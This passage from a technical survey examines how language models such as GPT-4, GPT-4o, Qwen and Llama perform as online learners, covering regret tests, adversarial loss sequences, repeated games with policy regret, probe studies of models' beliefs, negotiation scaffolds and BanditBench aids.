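With 25 rounds, 17 falls out of 24 give a p-value of about 0.03, and 21 give about 0.0001. The experimenters skip this test when regret is negative, since that is already better than the goal.

The second test fits a power law. If regret grows like $c\,t^{\beta}$, then

$$\log R(t) = \beta \log t + \log c,$$

so the slope of a straight line through the logarithms estimates the exponent $\beta$. An exponent of 1 means linear growth, and anything below 1 means sublinear growth. Negative regret has no logarithm, so the experimenters enter −10 in its place, as if regret were about 0.00005. A few such rounds can shift the slope a lot.

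Both tests can show that average regret fell during the run, but an agent with linear regret can pass them. Suppose an agent earns 2 less than the best action would in the first round and 1 less in every later round. Its regret after $t$ rounds is $t + 1$, which is linear, but its average regret, $1 + 1/t$, falls every round, so the sign test gives its smallest possible p-value. The fitted exponent over 25 rounds is 0.84, which also looks sublinear. Over 500 rounds it is 0.97, close to the linear value of 1, so long runs are much more informative.

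The p-value formula also treats the steps as independent coin flips, even though successive averages share nearly all their data. In this example, one bad round causes all 24 falls. The regression's p-value in standard software tests whether the slope differs from zero, but the question here is whether the slope is below 1.

Both tests cover only the sequences that the experimenters tried, so passing on four kinds of sequence can't establish that a model is no-regret. A failure on one kind can refute this if it persists as the run gets longer.

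### Results over 500 rounds

Resending the whole history every round makes the cost grow with the square of the number of rounds, so Park and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to the cheaper GPT-4o for longer runs. GPT-4o still passed in most cases over 100 rounds of random losses and 200 rounds of trending or periodic ones. For 500 rounds, they also replaced the raw history with the total loss of each action. The table shows the fitted exponents and, in the last column, GPT-4o's p-value on the sign test.

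| Losses, 500 rounds | GPT-4o | Hedge | Follow-the-perturbed-leader | Sign test, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | below 0.01 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 | below 0.01 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Periodic | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

All of GPT-4o's exponents are below 1, which Park and colleagues count as sublinear regret. But the difference from the baselines on uniform losses is large. With an exponent of 0.85, ten times as many rounds reduce average regret by 29%, compared with 60% for an exponent of 0.60 and 67% for 0.52.

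In the study, GPT-4o did relatively worse with totals than the models had done with raw history. Missing information can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and the baselines, because both baselines also use the past only through these totals.

### Are random losses too easy?

One objection to these results is that even follow-the-leader, which always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far, does well on random losses. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this rule is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

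The objection holds for the uniform and Gaussian sequences. In the Gaussian case, the two actions' mean losses differ by 3.3 in expectation, while the noise in the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With a gap of that size, the action that does better in the first round is the better action 99% of the time, so follow-the-leader's regret soon stops growing.

This also applies to the linear trends. When two options' losses change linearly, which option has the lower total loss can change only once after the first round, and the totals are equal at that point. An agent that switches then has lost no more than if it had played the option it switched to from the start, to within a round or two of losses.

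The periodic losses are easy for a different reason. Each action's loss follows a sine wave that averages about 5 per round in the long run. An agent that ignores the history and always gives each action a probability of 0.5 also loses about 5 per round on average. Its regret stays bounded for most frequencies, which probably explains why all three exponents in that row are so low.

Park and colleagues defend the random sequences as a systematic way to generate many different losses, and note that they compute regret on the losses that actually occurred. This makes the measure valid but doesn't make the sequences difficult. Low regret on them shows that a model can add up numbers and mostly choose the action with the better total. The study tested separately whether a model can cope with arbitrary losses, using sequences designed to defeat follow-the-leader.

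### Patterns and summaries

The first of these was the textbook case described earlier, in which a loss of 10 alternates between the actions and follow-the-leader always picks the wrong one. GPT-4 had low regret here. It detected the alternation from the raw history and predicted which action would bring the loss next.

Another sequence alternates in the same way for the first 100 or 200 of its 500 rounds. After that, action 1 loses 10 in every round and action 2 loses nothing. With 200 alternating rounds, the best fixed action is action 2, which loses 1,000 in total. An agent that predicted every round correctly would lose nothing and have a regret of −1,000. GPT-4 achieved negative regret when given the raw history, and it adjusted after the pattern changed. When given only the totals, it had much larger regret than either baseline.

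The summary hurt performance because it discards the order of the losses. After 200 rounds, both actions have a total loss of 1,000. The totals would be the same if action 1 had incurred all its losses in the first 100 rounds and action 2 in the next 100, so they don't show that the losses alternated. After 199 rounds, the totals are 1,000 for action 1 and 990 for action 2, so action 2 looks slightly better just before it incurs a loss of 10. The summary also makes the change of pattern harder to see. Ten rounds after the change, the raw history ends with ten losses in a row for action 1, while the summary shows totals of 1,100 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2.

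Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a summary helped on their bandit, where each button's success rate is fixed and the order of the rewards carries no information. The benefit of a summary therefore depends on whether the environment stays the same, which the agent may not know in advance.

### Two sequences that defeated GPT-4

Park and colleagues then made the alternating sequence less regular. One action has a random loss between 9 and 10, and the other has a loss of $25/t$ in round $t$, capped at 10. The two actions swap roles every round. Their losses are nearly the same at first, so the pattern is hard to see, but by round 25 the smaller loss is only 1.

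Once the gap between the two actions' total losses has opened up, the action with the lower total always has the higher loss in the next round, so favoring it is harmful. An agent that ignored past losses and always gave both actions a probability of 0.5 would have a regret of only about 2 by round 25. In 20 runs each, neither GPT-4 nor the newer GPT-4 Turbo passed either test, so Park and colleagues couldn't reject linear regret.

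The other sequence adapts to the agent. In each round the model states its two probabilities, and the program then assigns a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the likelier action in round $t$, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of rounds in which action 1 and action 2 were the likelier one. The agent's regret is then

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} 10\,p_t - 10 \min(n_1, n_2).$$

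An agent that puts all its weight on a single action each round loses 10 per round. Exactly one of the two actions has a loss of 10 in each round, so their total losses over $T$ rounds add up to $10T$, and the better action loses at most 5 per round on average. The agent's regret is therefore at least 5 per round, however it chooses. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* states that every deterministic algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least 1/2 per round, which corresponds to 5 on this scale.

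Some randomness isn't enough to avoid regret. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the explanation quoted earlier, lead to a loss of 8 and a regret of at least 3 per round. The agent has to stay close to an even split, which loses about 5 per round, the same as the best fixed action if both actions have equal total losses.

But the two actions' total losses have to stay roughly equal. If the agent gives exactly 0.5 to each action and the program breaks every tie against action 1, action 2 never incurs a loss and regret is again 5 per round. Hedge avoids this by giving slightly more probability to the action with the lower total. That action then takes the next loss, which brings the totals closer.

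GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed both tests on this sequence too. These failures don't prove that regret grows linearly, because the runs may have been too short. But the sequence can be built from just two actions and a one-line rule, so it is a serious counterexample to the idea that GPT-4 is a general no-regret learner. Small networks that Park and colleagues trained specifically to lower regret did about as well as the baselines on both sequences.

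### An explanation from noisy human choices

Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict text can have low regret because it learned from records of imperfect human choices. Economists often model such choices by quantal response, which assumes that people perceive payoffs with some noise and pick the option that looks best to them.

The study's example is a text that lists how often a user clicked on each of three films, followed by a survey answer naming the user's favourite. The clicks are a noisy sign of an unstated preference, which the answer reflects directly. A model trained to predict the answer has to estimate from the clicks how likely each film is to be the favourite.

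In the formal version, each action has a hidden true loss $z(a)$. The text contains $t$ noisy observations of it, $\ell_1(a), \dots, \ell_t(a)$, and then names the action that is best according to $z$. Suppose that $z$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and that each observation adds independent normal noise with the same variance. By Bayes' rule, the belief about $z(a)$ after $t$ observations is normal, with

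$$\text{mean } \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_i(a) \quad \text{and variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{t+1}.$$

A perfectly trained model would give each action the probability that it is the best one under this belief. That is the same as drawing a value for each action and taking the lowest. Multiplying all the values by $t+1$ doesn't change which is lowest, so the choice becomes

$$a_{t+1} = \arg\min_a \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_i(a) + \sigma\sqrt{t+1}\;\varepsilon(a) \right],$$

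where $\varepsilon(a)$ is standard normal noise. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, with noise that grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Take $\sigma = 1$ and two actions whose totals differ by 5. The model would choose the better one with probability 0.76 after 24 rounds, but only 0.64 after 99 rounds, because the same lead is weaker evidence in a longer record.

With $d$ actions and losses of at most 1, this rule has regret of at most $4(\sigma + 1/\sigma)\sqrt{T \ln d}$ on any sequence of losses. This is surprising because the argument assumes training data with only fixed preferences, yet the bound holds even when losses change arbitrarily.

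The assumptions are strong. The text must name the truly best action, and the model must reproduce the distribution of its training text exactly. Park and colleagues relax some of the others. The distribution of $z$ needn't be normal, though without normality the regret bound has a small extra term. The conditions also need to hold only for text that follows a decision-making prompt, not for all the training data. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, and the researchers call their account hypothetical.

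A simpler argument in the study is that a model that closely imitates people will have about the same regret as they do. This argument alone can't explain sublinear regret. The proof multiplies the allowance for imperfect imitation by $T$, so even a small constant error could add linear regret.

To test the main explanation, Park and colleagues used half of the data from the random, trending and periodic sequences to find the $\sigma$ that best matched GPT-4's probabilities. On the other half, the fitted rule's regret was close to GPT-4's. This is fairly weak support, since the sequences are easy enough for many rules to have similar regret. The researchers also didn't compare the proposed noise with alternatives such as Hedge.

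The two failures are more informative because the regret bound holds on every sequence. A model that followed this rule would also have had sublinear regret on the noisy alternating and adaptive sequences, but GPT-4 didn't. Even when Park and colleagues allowed a separate noise level for each round, the rule couldn't reproduce GPT-4's behavior. They conclude that GPT-4 can imitate noisy human choice but doesn't always do so. That fits the results but doesn't explain what GPT-4 does the rest of the time or when it switches.

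### Changing environments and bandit feedback

The appendix covers 25-round experiments in which losses change by a limited amount. In the gradual version, each loss moves by at most $1/\sqrt{t}$ after round $t$. In the abrupt version, every loss $x$ becomes $10 - x$ at three random times, which reverses the ranking of the actions. The measure is dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best action in each round. The baselines restart at regular intervals to discard old losses.

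For bandit feedback, the program draws an action from the model's probabilities, reveals only that action's loss, and corrects the loss for the probability of drawing that action, as in the study's stochastic bandit. The table gives average dynamic regret.

| Feedback and change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Follow-the-regularised-leader | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, gradual | 12.6 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 35.2 |
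| Full, abrupt | 30.0 | 33.7 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| Bandit, gradual | 21.4 | 28.4 | 37.6 | 36.4 |
| Bandit, abrupt | 35.9 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 38.8 |

GPT-4 clearly did best when losses changed gradually, but the baselines were weak. With two actions whose losses start as random numbers between 0 and 10, always splitting evenly between them has an expected dynamic regret of about 42, so the restarting algorithms barely improved on ignoring the losses. These algorithms are designed to limit regret on long, difficult sequences, and 25 rounds give them little time to learn.

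Abrupt changes with bandit feedback were the hardest case, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 showed evidence of sublinear regret in it. GPT-3.5's exponent was 1.01. GPT-4's was 0.95, with a p-value of 0.42 on the sign test. Park and colleagues list GPT-3.5 as the only model without sublinear regret in this case.

On the four original kinds of sequence, GPT-4 with bandit feedback did about as well as the bandit versions of the two baselines. The program handled part of the task by supplying the corrected losses, but a model can still misuse them. In one printed explanation, apparently from a bandit run, the model gives total rewards of 130.9 and 33.4 for two actions and averages of 10.1 and 8.4. These averages imply that it divided each total by the number of rounds in which that action came up, 13 and 4. The correction already accounts for how often each action comes up, so the model should have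 divided both totals by all 17 rounds, which would have given averages of 7.7 and 2.0, a much clearer difference.

### Later evidence from expert advice

In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B. In each round, four experts predict whether an outcome will be 0 or 1, and the model makes its own prediction before seeing the result. The result shows which experts were right, so the model gets full-information feedback. The prompt doesn't recommend an algorithm.

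When DeepSeek-V3 was given only the growing history, its regret was close to that of two crude rules. One takes a majority vote among the experts and ignores their records, and the other follows whoever was right in the previous round. Anand and colleagues infer that the model relied on the last few rounds and didn't keep a running estimate of each expert's accuracy. Majority voting leads to high regret over many rounds. A small network in the same study that learned to vote this way had a regret of 146 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 5 for Hedge.

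DeepSeek-V3's regret fell considerably when it could write itself a short note after each round and read it in the next, but it stayed higher than that of algorithms like Hedge. The notes recorded how often each expert had been right, which is the information Hedge uses. They lost nothing important, because each expert's accuracy was fixed. The models in the study by Park and colleagues often computed such totals without being asked, but their prompts listed every action's reward as a number. In the expert task, a model must first compare each prediction with the outcome to work out which experts were right.

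## Language models playing repeated games

Park and colleagues also let language models play repeated games against each other and found mostly low regret. But players can have low external regret and still earn very little, so it also matters how they behave and how their opponents would have reacted to different play.

### Low regret with hidden payoffs

Park and colleagues used the same protocol as in their full-information experiments, except that the other players' choices now determined the payoff of each action. The models never saw the payoff matrix, which lists the payoffs for each combination of actions. After each round, a program calculated the average payoff that each of a model's actions would have earned against the other players' action probabilities, and added these figures to that model's prompt.

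The two-player games were of six types from a standard classification: win-win, prisoner's dilemma, unfair, cyclic, biased and second best. Park and colleagues ran each type 20 times. They also generated 50 three-player and 50 four-player games, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 10.

In most cases, the models passed the two tests for sublinear regret described earlier. Their regret was also lower than that of the two baseline algorithms in most games, and GPT-4's was occasionally negative.

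These games may be easier than they look. Park and colleagues note that opponents who follow a learning algorithm may be less adversarial than arbitrary losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, one action pays more whatever the other player does, so a player can identify it from the first round of feedback. In any game, once the opponents settle on fixed actions, the payoffs stop changing and even the greedy rule does well. The cyclic type is a better test because, for any pair of fixed actions, some player gains by switching.

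Park and colleagues conclude that equilibria emerge in the long run when language models play each other. This would require every player's average regret to go to zero, but the main plots show only one player's regret in each game. Even if the models did reach an equilibrium, it could be bad for every player.

### Why cooperation has high external regret

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, a player earns the following:

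| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

If both players cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 300. External regret is calculated with the other player's choices held fixed. Constant defection against 100 rounds of cooperation would have earned 500, so each player's regret is 200. If both defect for 100 rounds, each earns 100 and has a regret of 0, because cooperating against a defector would have earned nothing.

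Defection is always the best fixed action in hindsight, so every round of cooperation adds to regret. Let $n_{CC}$ be the number of rounds in which both players cooperated, and $n_{CD}$ the number in which the player cooperated and the other defected. Then

$$R_{\text{ext}}(T) = 2\,n_{CC} + n_{CD}.$$

A model can therefore have sublinear regret in the prisoner's dilemma only if it ends up defecting almost all the time. Other payoffs change the two coefficients but not this conclusion.

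Hiding the payoff matrix makes cooperation even less likely. If both players defect from the start, each sees every round that defecting paid 1 and cooperating would have paid 0. The prompt doesn't show that each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use the same game in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* to show the limits of external regret. Mutual defection is the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium, so two players with vanishing external regret must converge to it, even though the repeated game has equilibria with higher payoffs for both.

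### Policy regret

Policy regret compares the player's earnings with what a different way of playing would have earned if the opponent had been able to react to it. Suppose the opponent follows a rule $\sigma$ that determines its action in each round from the player's earlier actions. If $u(a,b)$ is the player's payoff from action $a$ against action $b$, policy regret is

$$R_{\text{pol}}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\bigl(a,\sigma_t(a,\dots,a)\bigr) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\bigl(a_t,\sigma_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\bigr).$$

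The first sum replays the game from the beginning with action $a$ in every round, including the opponent's responses to it.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Against such a player, constant cooperation earns 300 over 100 rounds. Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The table compares the two measures for several pairs of players.

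| Player | Opponent | Player's total | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat, but defects first | 100 | 0 | 197 |

Against tit-for-tat, cooperation has no policy regret and defection has a lot, which is the reverse of their ranking under standard regret. The two measures agree if the opponent cooperates unconditionally, because defecting would not have changed the opponent's later moves.

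In the last two rows, both players defect in all 100 rounds, so the records of play are identical. But policy regret is 0 against the first opponent and 197 against the second, because the second would have started cooperating if the player had. Policy regret, unlike external regret, therefore can't be computed from the record and the payoffs alone. If the opponent is a language model, an experimenter can replay the game from the start with different actions to see how it would have reacted. This is much harder with people because they remember the first game.

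The formula above compares the player only with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues propose a broader version, in which the alternative strategy may also react to past play and change over time. The best strategy against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302. A player who always cooperates earns 2 less, however long the game lasts. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so they have sublinear regret under this measure.

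No algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate forever if the player opens with a particular move and defect forever otherwise. A player who guesses wrong can never again earn more than 1 per round, whatever it learns later. Liu and colleagues prove that regret grows linearly in the worst case and that low regret requires limits on the players' memory. Their algorithms work under such limits, for example when opponents behave similarly after similar histories. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where hunting together pays best but hunting alone is safer, reducing their measures of regret could lead to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

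### Predicting the other player

Other researchers measure play directly, for example by how often models cooperate or coordinate. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in games that include the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different events, but both would rather attend the same event than go separately. Each player's best choice depends on where the other goes, so each has to anticipate the other's choice.

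Akata and colleagues improved coordination by prompting the model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain of thought. Kang (2026) summarizes this and similar work in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, noting that cooperation can emerge but is sensitive to the opponent and to seemingly minor changes in the prompt.

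Kang then asks whether agents that predict and respond will settle into a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its whole strategy, including how it reacts to past moves. Kang answers with a theorem that extends 1993 work by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

The agent starts with a prior belief about its opponent's strategy and updates it by Bayes' rule after each round. If the prior gives some probability to the opponent's true strategy, the agent's predictions of future play become accurate. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the agent chooses the best response to its whole belief. Kang considers this unrealistic for language models, whose output is partly random. In Kang's version, the agent draws one strategy from its belief and plays the best response to it, much as Thompson sampling draws one success rate for each arm.

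Drawing a single strategy can lead to a worse choice, but Kang bounds the loss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $p_k$ is the probability the agent gives to strategy $k$, the expected loss relative to the best response to the whole belief is at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws give different strategies. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two strategies, the bound is 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. The loss disappears as the belief concentrates on the true strategy, or on a group of strategies that call for the same response. Each player then responds almost optimally to almost correct predictions, so play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

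The theorem has demanding conditions. In the version for agents that draw a single strategy, each agent chooses from a finite list of possible opponent strategies. The opponent's true strategy must be on the list, and play must eventually rule out any others that would call for a different response. The theorem also excludes games like matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. It gives no rate of convergence and doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach, which in the prisoner's dilemma could be permanent mutual defection.

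A second result is that agents predicting only the next move, as in social chain of thought, reach an equilibrium of the single-round game if their predictions become accurate. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player who considers only the next round has no reason to reward cooperation.

The theorem is not specific to language models. Kang's argument that language models meet its conditions relies on other studies that describe learning from a prompt as approximately Bayesian.

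### Tests of convergence with Qwen

Kang tested the predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which played against a copy of itself. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued after every round with probability 0.75, so the last round was not known in advance. Kang ran 20 games per condition and scored play in rounds 190 to 200.

The agent had three versions. The first chose its move directly, with the model's usual written reasoning switched off. The second predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In the third, the model named the strategy its opponent seemed to be using, from a list in the prompt, and a scaffold then simulated several possible replies and chose the one with the highest payoff.

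Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, the models played three economic games. In the promotion game, two firms choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. In the Samaritan game, a helper decides whether to support someone who may work or shirk. In the lemons game, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

In the first experiment, a round counted as a success if it fitted either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a specified cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three agents scored 100% in all five games, except that the direct agent scored 0% in the lemons game. The criterion is generous, because in the prisoner's dilemma it accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and in the battle of the sexes it accepts any round in which the players meet. Two players choosing at random would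 therefore succeed half the time in either game.

In the second experiment, only the cooperative equilibrium counted. The prompt described it and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In a third experiment, the agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations of their own rewards. The table gives the percentage of rounds that matched the cooperative pattern.

| Game | Direct | Predict first | Scaffold | Direct, unknown payoffs | Predict first, unknown payoffs | Scaffold, unknown payoffs |
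|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promotion | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

The scaffold's success supports the logic of the theorem, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can do this by itself, because the simulation performed the best-response step and the prompt nearly named the opponent's strategy. Agents given the same description of the cooperative equilibrium but no simulation never followed it when they knew the payoffs. Kang describes the experiment as a test of carrying out a target given favourable beliefs, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

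The zeros in the battle of the sexes are also hard to interpret. Kang describes taking turns between the two events as one cooperative equilibrium of this game. If that was the target, a pair that went to the same event every round would still have matched it in about half the rounds.

External regret would rank these agents in the opposite order. In Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator earns 5, so the cooperating scaffold has a regret of 2 per round. Two agents that always defect have no regret. But the scaffold's target strategy punishes a defection for three rounds, during which the defector can earn at most 0, so defecting once earns at most 5 over four rounds, while continued cooperation earns 12.

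### From observations to beliefs

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines the internals of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, to find which step fails. In the main test, the model played a game with actions A and B against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The other tests used a three-player version of a simple poker game and The Chameleon, a game in which one of four players doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide this.

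Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to measure what information the models had. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact about the game, such as the opponent's probability of choosing A, from the model's internal activity just before it answers. The researchers call these predictions the model's internal beliefs. They also asked the model directly for the same facts.

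The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

A probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw information in the prompt. The probes trained on the model's internal state beat chance on the Nash equilibrium and on which of two described types the opponent was, but the formula trained on the prompt did not. This suggests that the model had processed the information. The prompt formula did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's probability of choosing A, since counting past actions already gives a good estimate.

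The models' beliefs about the opponent's type became less accurate when the task required several steps. When the prompt gave each type's probability of choosing A, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type's probabilities differed between red and blue rounds, and was sometimes close to chance when the types differed only in their payoffs.

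The models also updated less well as the game went on. In one example from the study, the first type chooses A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, an A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. In general, after the opponent takes action $a$, the log-odds of type 1 against type 2 should change by

$$\log \frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)},$$

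where $\pi_1(a)$ and $\pi_2(a)$ are the two types' probabilities of taking that action. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the actual changes in belief correlated with this prediction. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In Llama, the changes had about the right size at first and later became too small.

### From beliefs to actions

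The models often made poor use of their internal beliefs. In about 95% of the two-action games, the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. That figure is a little misleading, because a model that gives even a small probability to the worse action counts as having room to improve. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's gain over random play was only 34.4% of the gain from always choosing the best response to the opponent's true strategy.

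The opponent doesn't react to the player, so external and policy regret are the same, and the shortfall from the best response is the expected regret per round. Llama's regret was therefore about 66% of a random player's. Playing best responses to its internal beliefs would have removed 96.2% of that regret.

Poor beliefs can't be the whole explanation. The payoffs were random, so in about half the games one action was better whatever the opponent did, and the player needed no belief about the opponent. A simple program that counted the opponent's past actions and responded to the frequencies would probably have beaten the models by a wide margin. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the probes found the beliefs the model actually uses.

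Part of the problem was Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to Llama's internal belief, the model often gave A a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. The preference stayed with the letter A when the researchers changed the order of the actions.

Sobotka and colleagues also changed the beliefs directly by shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards those it made against such an opponent in only around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the choices much more but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

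Newer commercial models did better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost all tests and mostly lost the preference for one letter. Their updating still deteriorated, but more slowly. For GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, best responses to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games but 28.1% of three-action games.

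### Do the two studies conflict?

The experimental results are compatible because a model can identify its opponent's strategy well enough for Kang's scaffold to work and still respond poorly when it has to choose by itself. The scaffold simulates possible replies and picks the best one, and Sobotka and colleagues found the largest losses at that step.

The high scores of Kang's simpler agents don't contradict the probe study either. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best choice in any single round, so an agent can reach equilibrium without predicting anything. In the battle of the sexes, two copies of the same model may choose the same option because they share a default. Sobotka and colleagues drew new payoffs for each game, so always making the same choice would often have been wrong.

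Researchers disagree about whether ordinary models meet the theorem's conditions. Kang argues that equilibrium play can come from the models' own reasoning and learning. The probe study found that three models answering without written reasoning updated less and less like Bayesian learners and often failed to choose the best response. The theorem as it stands doesn't apply to such models. The evidence on models that reason in writing is more favourable to Kang, but these models weren't perfect Bayesian learners either.

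Weak updating may only delay convergence. In the example with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63, a Bayesian learner facing the first type needs about 12 rounds on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. A learner whose updates are half as large needs about 24. But if the updates keep shrinking towards zero, the learner may never become confident. The probe study covered too few rounds to distinguish these cases.

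### Repeated negotiation

Negotiations in ordinary language are a more realistic test, but they are harder to score. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated the price of an item 20 times in a row, with their earlier negotiations in the prompt. The seller had a secret cost and the buyer a secret budget. The researchers tried 49 pairs of prompts, such as a cunning buyer against a fair-minded seller. For most pairs, an agent's average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

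Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models may fail to adapt even when asked to. The result is suggestive, but reward alone can't show whether the models adapted. If the cost is 60 and the budget is 100, every deal divides the same 40 between the two sides, so two agents that improved equally could keep earning 20 each. Computing regret would require knowing how the other side would have responded to different offers.

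A scaffold significantly improved the agent's performance. In it, a second model imitates the opponent's average behavior in past negotiations. The agent proposes several strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation against this imitation for each one, and plays the strategy with the best simulated result.

The method adapts smooth fictitious play, in which a player responds, with some random noise, to how often the opponent has played each action. In a game with a fixed payoff matrix, this is equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader and has the same no-regret guarantee. The guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to free-text negotiations, where the scaffold can only compare a few simulated strategies.

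Even with a fixed payoff matrix, the guarantee covers only external regret. Smooth fictitious play ignores how the opponent reacts to its moves, so it settles on defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even against tit-for-tat.

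## Summaries, algorithmic hints and demonstrations in BanditBench

In several of the experiments so far, a program did part of the agent's work, so the model may have contributed little to an agent's low regret. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of help on the same bandit tasks, which makes it easier to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

### The tasks and the models

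BanditBench has 16 ordinary bandit tasks and two in which the best choice depends on the user. The ordinary tasks have 5 or 20 arms, which are either videos with meaningless names like "AA" or clothes with names like "Supreme Sylvan Sandals".

In half of the ordinary tasks, rewards are 0 or 1. In the easy version, the best arm has a success rate of 0.75 and the others 0.25. In the hard version, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the GPT-4 study. In the other half of the tasks, each arm's rewards are normally distributed around its average. The hard version has more noise, but by the paper's formula the arms' averages spread out by the same factor, so it is the same problem on a larger scale.

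Nie and colleagues tested four Google models from 2024, the small open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each agent played each task 30 times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. The prompts printed in the paper all advise the model to balance exploration and exploitation, and those with raw history ask for a choice with no explanation.

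### What a win rate measures

Rewards on different scales can't be averaged directly, so the main measure is a pairwise win rate. For each task, a t-test compares the total rewards of two agents over their 30 runs. The agent with the higher average wins if the difference is significant at the 5% level; otherwise neither wins. An agent's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins across all opponents and tasks. The paper lists 33 agents for the ordinary tasks, including UCB, so each score is based on 32 opponents × 16 tasks = 512 comparisons.

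A win rate doesn't show the size of the wins. It also counts ties against both players, so two equally good agents lower each other's scores. It depends on the choice of opponents too. Of the 33 players, 14 are versions of Gemma, and none of those scored above 10.5%. An agent that always beat those 14 and never beat anyone else would score 44%, close to Pro's score with raw history.

### What each aid leaves to the model

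| Aid | What the model receives | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every past choice and reward | Compute averages, judge how uncertain they are, and weigh one against the other |
| Summarised history | Each arm's count and average reward | Judge the uncertainty and weigh it against the average |
| UCB components | The same, plus UCB's bonus for each arm | Add two numbers per arm and pick the largest sum |
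| Example runs | A history, plus five records of UCB playing | Work out UCB's rule from the records and apply it |
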